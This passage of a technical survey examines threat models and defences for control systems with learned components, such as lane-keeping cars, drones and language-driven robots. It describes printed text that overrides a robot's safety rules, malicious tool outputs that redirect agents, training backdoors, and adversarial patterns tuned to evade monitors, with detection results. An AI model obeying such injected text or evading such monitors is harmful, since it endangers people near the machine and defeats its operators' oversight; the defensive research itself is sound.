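In a conventional loop, the sensors supply the measurements and the operator supplies the set point r. An attacker who controls every sensor can deceive the controller about where the car is, but cannot change where the car is supposed to be. In a robot run by a vision-language model, the set point becomes

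r = h(instruction, z)

where h is the model and z is the camera image. Anyone who can put words in front of the camera may therefore influence the robot's goal. Ma and colleagues describe SHAWSHANK, an automated method for writing texts that override a robot's safety rules when it finds them in its surroundings. The attacker never has to speak to the robot or use its chat interface.

Databases have a similar problem when an attacker types a command into a field meant for a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from the user's text, so that the database never runs that text as code. A language model has no equally strict way to separate instructions from information.

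Attacks can also enter by routes other than cameras. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) considers language-model agents that use outside programs through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. A malicious tool can return text that changes what the agent does next. If agents can delegate work to each other, a compromised agent may also get another agent to use tools that the compromised one cannot reach. Neither the tool nor the other agent has to be part of the original control loop.

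A false sign is a control attack by the definition used so far, because it changes the goal, but it enters through a sensor. The classical scheme uses one label for both the entry point and the part of the loop that the attacker corrupts. Attacks on systems that follow language need two labels, one for where the input enters and one for what it changes, and the second label must allow for "instruction".

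### Is safety a property of the state?

Much of the theory defines safety by a set of allowed states, such as offsets of less than 90 centimetres. This definition still works for lane keeping, even with a learned controller, because the lane's width does not depend on the car's perception of the road.

Safety is harder to define for a robot with open-ended tasks. In an example from Ma and colleagues, pushing an object to the edge of a table may be right when someone is cleaning but dangerous when a person is nearby. Engineers can often handle this by adding the person's position to the state. Ma and colleagues also describe ANNIE, a study that uses industrial safety standards to grade a robot's violations as critical, dangerous or risky, based on its speed, its distance from people and its collisions. These are all physical quantities, so the classical approach can be extended to cover them.

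A method by Brunke and colleagues translates safety rules from ordinary language into formal limits. Ma and colleagues object that such methods typically depend on rules that experts wrote in advance, which may not cover a new situation.

Adding variables to the classical framework does not help when the harm is that the system carries out the wrong person's wishes. If a printed note makes a robot arm put apples in the wrong basket, the arm and the apples end up exactly where they would if the operator had asked for that basket. An engineer cannot distinguish the attack from correct behaviour without a record of the legitimate instruction and a rule about who may change it. The framework therefore needs a separate category for violations of the operator's intent.

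### Is embodied AI a different kind of problem?

*Embodied AI* is AI that acts on the world through a physical system, such as a robot or a car. Ma and colleagues argue that neither language-model flaws nor classical CPS flaws, taken separately, explain many of its failures. They attribute these failures to mismatches between the parts of the system, and give four reasons:

- A plan can make sense in words but be physically unsafe, because words leave out force, friction and timing.
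- The same action can be safe in one physical state and harmful in another.
- Small errors can grow as they pass from perception to decisions and then to actions.
- Actions that are safe one at a time, or safe at one level of the software, can combine into unsafe behaviour.

Ma and colleagues consider a robot in which a language model chooses a goal, a planner turns the goal into a path, and a controller follows the path. Each part may do well by its own measure but pass on too little information. If someone asks the robot to take a wine glass to the sink, the planner may receive only two positions, and the controller only a path between them, so neither accounts for the glass being fragile. Testing each part separately might find no fault. They also point out that a controller with formal safety guarantees can carry out an unsafe goal without breaking any of its own limits.

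The opposing view is that the concepts of entry points, attacker resources and stealthiness still apply to learned systems if the sensor model is general enough. This view comes more from researchers who have applied the classical approach to such systems than from direct replies to Ma and colleagues. Khazraei and colleagues replaced the matrix C with an unknown camera function and defined stealth by comparing probability distributions, which does not require a linear plant. They still ask where the attacker enters, with what resources, and whether any detector could notice the attack. Zhang and colleagues likewise trace attacks on learned perception from a physical entry point to a collision.

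Hatami and colleagues unintentionally give this view some support. They argue that AI agents bring risks beyond traditional threat models, but their scheme describes a threat by where the parties interact, what form the false content takes and what the attacker can do. The entries are new, but the structure resembles the classical one. They also warn that generative models can invent physically consistent sensor readings that pass an anomaly detector. The theory of covert attacks and fake states already predicts that consistent data will pass. Generative models may let attackers produce such data with less knowledge of the plant.

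The two sides mostly discuss different machines. Zhang and colleagues exclude end-to-end driving and foundation models from their analysis, and say they do not treat stealthiness systematically. Ma and colleagues are most concerned with robots that interpret instructions. The classical approach's success on modular cars is therefore weak evidence that it would work on those robots.

Control theory can accommodate two of the four reasons. It has always treated the result of an action as dependent on the state, and Ma and colleagues use the standard equation for this. Suppose a robot holds a 300-gram glass between two fingers, each pressing with 6 newtons. If the friction coefficient is 0.3, the grip can support 3.6 newtons, which is more than the glass's weight of about 2.9 newtons. If the glass is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.2, the same grip can support only 2.4 newtons and the glass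 slips. Engineers have models that switch between gripping and sliding, but the robot still has to detect that the glass is wet.

The growth of errors around a loop is also a central subject of control theory. But Ma and colleagues identify a real difference in how systems handle uncertainty, which they say modules rarely pass on to each other. A Kalman filter calculates how uncertain its estimate is, whereas a planner that receives only an object's type and position has no information about how doubtful the detection was, so it cannot slow down in response.

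The classical framework is less able to account for the gap between words and physical safety, or for safe steps that combine into unsafe behaviour. Engineers can write some rules about sequences of states, such as a limit on total heat exposure. But the framework takes the goal and the set of safe states as given, so it provides no way to detect errors in either.

However, many of the failures that Ma and colleagues describe have no attacker. If a robot breaks a glass because its owner told it to hurry, a classification of attacks does not have to explain the accident. The same weakness becomes a security problem when someone deliberately chooses an instruction that sounds harmless but is dangerous in the robot's surroundings. Ma and colleagues also rely on examples and other researchers' tests without counting how many failures have each cause, so it is hard to assess their claim that existing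 theories miss "many" of them.

Ma and colleagues criticize the classical framework, but they also write that classical threat models "remain highly relevant" because robots still rely on the same physical components. Their case against the framework is strongest on goals and the definition of safety, and much weaker on sensors, actuators and clocks.

### What do practitioners use for the missing parts?

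No single standard covers every step from a training set to a moving car, so practitioners combine several. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (March 2025, the current edition), adds the missing life-cycle stage. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of learning, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

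NIST's taxonomy lists six capabilities an attacker may have against models that make predictions, such as lane detectors: control of the training data, the labels on that data, the model, the inputs it later receives or its source code, and the ability to query the model. Query access is a useful addition to the classical resources because an attacker can use it to test a pattern without touching the car. The taxonomy also includes *energy-latency attacks*, a counterpart to some timing attacks.

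The main limitation of NIST's taxonomy for control engineers is that it classifies harm to the AI system. It counts a misread stop sign as a violation of the model's integrity whether or not the car stops. It also leaves attacks that resemble conventional hacking, including attacks on the computers that run a model, to other taxonomies, so it would not cover a forged steering message on the CAN bus.

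MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains catalogues of attackers' methods, including ATT&CK for ICS, which covers industrial control systems. The current edition, version 20, lists 12 tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims, and 78 techniques for achieving them (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). The October 2026 release added AI-related techniques to the separate catalogue for business networks, while the new industrial techniques concerned running malicious code and communicating with compromised machines.

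MITRE covers attacks on AI systems in another catalogue, ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, explain that traditional security models remain essential but do not fully capture the routes that AI opens to attackers. MITRE's Secure AI project has helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and extend coverage of language models and agents. The project completed one phase of research with the April 2026 updates and is continuing. ATLAS now has monthly releases, so a threat analysis can soon become outdated. The security company Vectra AI, in *MITRE ATLAS explained*, reports that the number of techniques rose from 66 to 84 between October and November 2025.

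ATLAS includes physical attacks on perception. In the copy kept by MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, one entry covers both patterns on stickers or T-shirts and laser pointers aimed at sensors. A control engineer would class the first as scene manipulation and the second as signal spoofing. An analyst tracing an attack from a sticker to a steering motor also has to connect the AI and industrial catalogues.

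ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for carmakers published in 2021, requires them to identify what an attacker could damage, trace the possible attack paths, and rate each threat by its impact and feasibility. The feasibility rating can account for the attacker's time, expertise, knowledge, equipment and opportunity, so it is broader than the three classical resource axes. The standard covers a vehicle's whole life, including development and maintenance. But it sets out a general process and does not list attacks on trained models, so a team that follows it may still miss an attack it doesn't know about, such as a patch on the road that changes how a car steers.

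Government guidance is mainly for operators of industrial plants. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The risks it lists include process models that drift over time and ways to bypass safety procedures.

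Drift can help an attacker. As a plant ages, a model trained on old data predicts its behavior less accurately and the residuals grow. If the operator raises the alarm threshold to avoid false alarms, a bias injection can do more damage before anyone notices.

In April 2026, CISA and four partner agencies told critical infrastructure operators to assume that attackers are already inside their networks and to check every request for access, according to CSO Online's *Dismantle implicit trust in OT networks, CISA tells critical infrastructure operators* (2026). Those checks could stop a forged command, but not a patch placed on the road to mislead a vehicle's perception system.

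### One threat table for the lane-keeping car

A threat analysis for the lane-keeping car has to combine the classical entry points with the life-cycle stage and the attacker's influence on goals. The table does this for six attacks. Only the column for words on a sign assumes a version of the car that follows instructions in ordinary language. The table lists effects an attacker could cause under suitable conditions, and the evidence for several of them comes only from simulation or from other machines.

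| | Patch on the road | False camera images | Backdoor | Words on a sign | Shifted clock | Forged steering message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry point** | Scene | Camera data inside the car | Training data or simulator, then the scene | Scene, which the model reads as an instruction | Sensor clock or synchronisation messages | CAN bus |
| **Life-cycle stage** | Operation | Operation | Training and operation | Operation | Operation | Operation |
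| **Attacker resources** | Access to the road, and the lane model or a similar one | Control of images and other sensor data, and a model of the car | Control of part of the training, and a printed trigger | A printed sign, and often queries to the model | Access to the car's network or software | Access to the bus and knowledge of its messages |
| **Broken assumption** | False beliefs require false measurements; small errors have small effects | An attack is an added term in a known equation | The attack happens during operation | Data and commands are separate; safety is a property of the state | Data have correct times and arrive in order | The plant receives the action that the controller commanded |
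| **System-level effect** | The car leaves its lane if the error lasts for enough frames | The car drifts out of its lane while its data show it centred | The car drives normally until the trigger appears, then takes the attacker's action | The car steers accurately towards the wrong goal | The car misplaces itself or other vehicles, and may leave its lane or collide | The car turns whatever the controller commands |

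## Which defences still work?

No single defence covers all six attacks on the lane-keeping car. Watermarking and authenticated clocks do not protect against a patch on the road, and secure state estimation needs enough other sensors to outweigh false camera readings. The defences in this table act on more of the loop, but each depends on something the attacker has not corrupted.

| Defence | What it can stop | What it depends on |
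|---|---|---|
| Consistency monitor | Mislabelled objects and some false sensor data | Data that contradict the false data |
| Backup controller | A faulty or backdoored policy | An accurate estimate of the state |
| Trusted hardware | Changes to the controller while it runs | Genuine inputs and a sound model of normal behaviour |
| Recovery after an alarm | Sensor attacks that a detector catches early | A good model of the plant and a recent, uncorrupted estimate |
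| Robust training and certified bounds | Small changes to an input | An attack no larger than the assumed limit |

### Does an object move like its label?

A pattern on the back of a van may make the car behind classify the van as a pedestrian and brake hard. But the pattern doesn't change how the van moves, and no pedestrian moves at 40 miles an hour. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes PercepGuard, a monitor built to detect this mismatch. A tracker outlines each object with a box in every frame. PercepGuard uses a small neural network to classify the object from the positions and sizes of about five successive boxes, without using the pixels, and raises an alarm if the result differs from the detector's label.

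PercepGuard raised false alarms on 5 per cent of normal tracks in real recordings and 8 per cent in simulation. A car that passes 100 objects would get at least five false alarms on average. Man and colleagues recommend sending each alarm to the planner as a warning, because a car that ignored the object might hit a real pedestrian.

They also tested attackers who knew the monitor and optimised a pattern to fool both networks at once.

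| Attacker | Data the monitor used | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know the monitor | Boxes | 99.6–100% |
| Knows the monitor, small patch | Boxes | 99% |
| Knows the monitor, large patch | Boxes | 86% |
| Knows the monitor, pattern over more than half the image | Boxes | 42% |
| Knows the monitor, large patch | Boxes and speeds | 99% |
| As above, and falsifies the car's speed sensor | Boxes and speeds | 85% |
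| As above, and falsifies the LiDAR too | Boxes and speeds | 73% |

Adding speeds appears to help greatly until the attacker falsifies them too. But the rows with speeds come from simulation, while those without come from real recordings, so the difference in data may explain part of the improvement.

In road tests with a screen or projector, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. Both misses happened at 2 miles an hour, when a vehicle moves about as fast as a person. PercepGuard cannot detect an attack that hides an object, because an undetected object has no box or label to compare.

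### Attackers who plan for the monitor

Other teams have found PercepGuard less effective. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested it on 147 sequences in which an attack caused cars to be misclassified as pedestrians. PercepGuard's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.781. The detection and false-alarm rates first reported for PercepGuard would give an F1 of about 0.97 if attacked and normal sequences were equally common. F1 depends on the mix of sequences, so the comparison is rough.

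*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that leaves a car's label unchanged but shifts its bounding box slightly to mislead the software that predicts its path. PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes, presumably because a slightly shifted car still moves like a car. The paper proposes checking whether a vehicle could physically make the apparent movement. This check could catch an impossible jump but would miss a false movement that a real car could make.

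*FlyTrap* (2025) gives the most detailed evidence on monitors under attack. It studies drones that follow a person and judge their distance by the size of the person's bounding box. The attacker holds an umbrella printed with a pattern that makes the tracker shrink the box. If the box halves in height, the person seems twice as far away, and the drone flies closer until the box regains its original size. The label "person" remains correct, and a small, slow-moving box is consistent with it. Designing the pattern to evade PercepGuard as well reduced the attack's success rate against one tracker only slightly, from 78.7 to 76.8 per cent.

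A stricter monitor also estimates the parts of a tracked object. Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) reported in *VOGUES* that an attacker who knew their method would need perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on trackers. The umbrella tests were less favourable. The table gives average alarm rates across four trackers.

| What the camera records | Alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Normal tracking | 3.7% |
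| An ordinary umbrella | 66.3% |
| The attack umbrella | 88.8% |
| An attack umbrella designed to evade the monitor | 52.4% |

An ordinary umbrella set off more alarms than the evasive attack did, so an operator who raised the alarm threshold enough to tolerate ordinary umbrellas would probably miss most evasive attacks too.

The researchers also flew three consumer drones against a printed umbrella, ten times each. One drone came within half a metre of the attacker in six flights, and another did so in eight. These flights confirm the threat to real products, but they provide no evidence about the defence because the researchers did not use them to test the pattern designed to evade monitors.

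*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the check from single objects to the relationships among all the objects in a scene. It reports that the extended check resists attackers who know how it works. The results for VOGUES suggest treating such claims cautiously until another team has tested them.

### Do the other sensors agree with the camera?

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *PhyScout*, compare what the car's other sensors and software report with what the camera records. For a reported movement of the car, the check works as follows:

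1. Software finds distinctive points in the image, such as the corners of buildings.
2. It compares successive frames to calculate where each point is in three dimensions.
3. It uses the reported movement to predict where each point should appear in the next image.
4. It measures the average gap between the predicted and actual positions.

If a point is X metres to the side and Z metres ahead, its horizontal position in the image is

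fX/Z + c

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels and c is the image centre. Suppose f is 1,000 and a false satellite signal makes the car appear to move 20 centimetres sideways. A point 10 metres ahead should then shift by 20 pixels and one 50 metres ahead by 4. If neither shifts, the reported movement is false. In a simulated attack that added about this much error per frame, the measured gap rose to 132, well above the alarm threshold of 40.

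PhyScout checks for hidden objects by predicting where a detected object's points should be after the object disappears from the detector's output. If the camera still records them there, PhyScout raises an alarm. An attack that hides an object from the start would escape this check, because the prediction relies on an earlier detection.

In simulation, PhyScout detected false data within 55 to 75 milliseconds, whereas the data took 208 milliseconds to affect Apollo's controls. On a small indoor robot, it detected every altered stop sign and raised no false alarms. However, the robot moved at only about 1 metre per second, and the simulations altered messages inside the driving software instead of reproducing physical attacks.

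Xu and colleagues also tested PhyScout against attackers who know the method. An attacker had to move more than 62 per cent of the image points to disrupt the check in one scene, and optimised patches barely changed the measured gap. In both tests, the attacker tried to make the gap larger, which would help to hide an object because that alarm is raised only when the points match. The tests do not cover an attacker who falsifies the car's position, and who therefore needs to keep the gap small. Someone who can replace the camera images with views from a fake state could do this, because PhyScout relies on the images being genuine.

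### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can limit the damage from a bad policy without finding out what is wrong with it. In the *Simplex* design from the 1990s, a complex controller runs the plant in normal operation, and a simple, verified controller takes over while it can still bring the plant back to a safe state. The complex controller can be a learned policy, and engineers do not have to prove anything about its weights or search it for backdoors.

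For the lane-keeping car, suppose that the offset x must stay below 90 centimetres. The car is moving sideways towards the lane line at speed v, and the backup can slow that movement at a rate a. The backup can keep the car in its lane as long as

x + v²/2a ≤ 0.9 metres

At a sideways speed of 0.6 metres per second and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the backup needs 18 centimetres to stop the sideways motion, so it has to take over by the time the offset reaches 72 centimetres. In practice it has to take over earlier, because the learned policy may act for one more step and the steering takes time to respond.

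The learned policy must also be unable to stop a safety controller from taking over. Longari and colleagues describe a drone design by Yoon and colleagues in which the unverified controller runs in a virtual machine and cannot directly operate the drone's hardware. A safety controller takes over when a monitor detects an anomaly.

This protection depends on the state estimate. If the estimated offset could be wrong by up to 30 centimetres, the backup has to take over at 42 centimetres instead of 72. With false images that show a centred car, the error has no such limit. The backup may never take over, and if it does, it steers by the same false data. An attacker could also make a centred car appear to be near one edge, so that the backup steers it towards the other.

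A backup, like limits on speed or steering, does not correct a wrong goal. It would still let the drone land on the wrong roof if both roofs were within the permitted area.

### What does trusted hardware protect?

An attacker who breaks into the car's computer could disable a monitor or a backup controller. Many processors therefore have a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated area whose code and data ordinary software cannot change. Longari and colleagues advise against putting the whole controller there, because the protected code would be larger and harder to verify, especially with machine learning, and each software update would give attackers another way in. Their system, CyFence, protects only the controller's inputs and parameters, a check on its behaviour, and the response to an alarm.

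The check verifies that each command arrives on time and that the controlled quantity stays within a band that narrows with time t:

set point ± e^(−ct)

The constant c comes from the loop's crossover frequency and phase margin. If c is 5 per second, the band narrows from 0.37 either side of the set point after 0.2 seconds to 0.007 after one second. A large deviation therefore leaves the band, and is detected, sooner than a small one.

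Longari and colleagues tested CyFence on simulated anti-lock brakes. The controller normally keeps wheel slip at 0.12, so the wheel turns 12 per cent slower than if it rolled freely. The attacker changed this set point, and CyFence switched to an unmodified second controller in response to the alarm. Without an attack, the car took 62.87 metres to slow from 35 to 5 metres per second.

| False set point | Time to alarm | Extra distance without CyFence | Extra distance with CyFence |
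|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 s | 0.76 m | 0.69 m |
| 0.5 | 0.29 s | 8.99 m | 1.32 m |
| 0.9 | 0.18 s | 27.81 m | 0.99 m |

The attack that took longest to detect did the least damage. The whole check took between 0.03 and 0.5 milliseconds of a 5-millisecond control cycle, depending on how the software calculated the band.

CyFence assumes that the sensor data arriving over the car's network are genuine. Trusted hardware could store an image of a patched road unaltered, and the lane-detection network would still misread it. Neither trusted hardware nor a signature on a model's file can reveal a backdoor introduced during training.

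The band also requires a linear loop with known stability margins, which a learned policy generally lacks. Longari and colleagues suggest that future versions could use machine learning to calculate the bounds, but those bounds would no longer follow from a proof about the loop.

### Recovering after an alarm

CyFence can recover by switching controllers because the measurements are still good. After a sensor attack, the car first has to work out where it is. One approach has three steps:

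1. The software stops using the suspect sensors.
2. It returns to an estimate saved before the attack and uses the recorded commands to predict the present state, with x̂(k+1) = Ax̂(k) + Bu(k).
3. A recovery controller brings the plant to a safe state before the prediction becomes too inaccurate.

The first step, like secure state estimation, requires enough sensors to identify the false one. The second step removes the false data, but also the measurements that normally correct the model's errors.

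The time available for recovery depends on the plant. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared stops in 5 seconds and 75 metres. If it starts in the centre of a straight lane with its heading off by 0.7 degrees, it drifts about 90 centimetres while stopping, just reaching the lane line. If the attack had already moved the car 30 centimetres to that side unnoticed, the heading error would have to be less than half a degree. On the unstable plant with A = 1.1, an initial error of 1 centimetre grows to more than a metre in 50 steps, so recovery has to be much faster.

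A slow detector makes recovery harder. If an attack might run for 400 steps before an alarm, the software needs a saved estimate at least 400 steps old. The model then has to predict across that whole period, and its error may be too large when recovery begins.

Li and colleagues describe designs that either combine attack detection with switching between estimators and controllers or use estimators that tolerate false data. Their own analysis assumes a linear plant with known matrices, so its guarantees do not extend directly to a system that estimates its state with a neural network.

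Longari and colleagues suggest that an alarm should shut down any robot for which no recovery action is always right. This may be reasonable in a factory, but a car that stopped at every alarm would be unusable with PercepGuard's false-alarm rate, and an attacker could stop it by triggering the alarm.

### What does a certified bound guarantee?

Adversarial training is meant to prevent the perception error. For each training image, the software searches for a small change that makes the network perform badly, then trains the network to give the right answer on the altered image. This usually makes the network harder to fool with similar changes, but doesn't prove that it will resist all of them. Action-robust training likewise doesn't prove that a controller will withstand all disturbed commands.

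A *certified bound* does provide a proof, but only for one input at a time. For an image z and a classifier f, it guarantees that

f(z + b) = f(z) for every change b with ‖b‖ ≤ ε

*Interval bound propagation* calculates the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take. In the earlier model of a stop sign with 10,000 pixels, changing every pixel by up to 0.004 can move the score by at most 0.4. If the score is 0.9 and the detector reports a sign above 0.5, changes smaller than 0.004 per pixel cannot hide the sign. But 0.004 is only about one brightness level out of 255, and if the score is 0.6, the guarantee covers changes only a quarter as large.

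Other methods certify against patches by classifying many small pieces of an image and taking a vote. If 80 of 100 pieces are classified as a stop sign and a patch can touch at most 20, at least 60 correct votes remain. This works only if the patch is no larger than the designers assumed. Xu and colleagues also object that certified methods need a lot of computation on the graphics processor, which the car's other software has to share.

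These guarantees cover few of the physical attacks on a control loop. Man and colleagues point out that physical patterns need not be small changes, because no person inspects each camera image. *FlyTrap* reports that existing certified methods and adversarial training mainly address misclassification, and that its researchers knew of none designed for trackers that follow a single object.

A valid certificate does not guarantee that the car will drive correctly. It shows that an attack cannot change the network's answer, but that answer may already be wrong. It also covers only one frame, and the car's response to that frame determines what the camera records next. If 95 per cent of frames had certificates, a camera running at 20 frames a second would still produce an uncertified frame about once a second.

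A guarantee for the whole loop needs a bound on the position error for every image the car's camera could capture in its lane, including attacked images. The earlier guarantee for the one-variable car relied on such a bound. Certificates for a set of test images do not provide one, because the camera will capture images outside that set.
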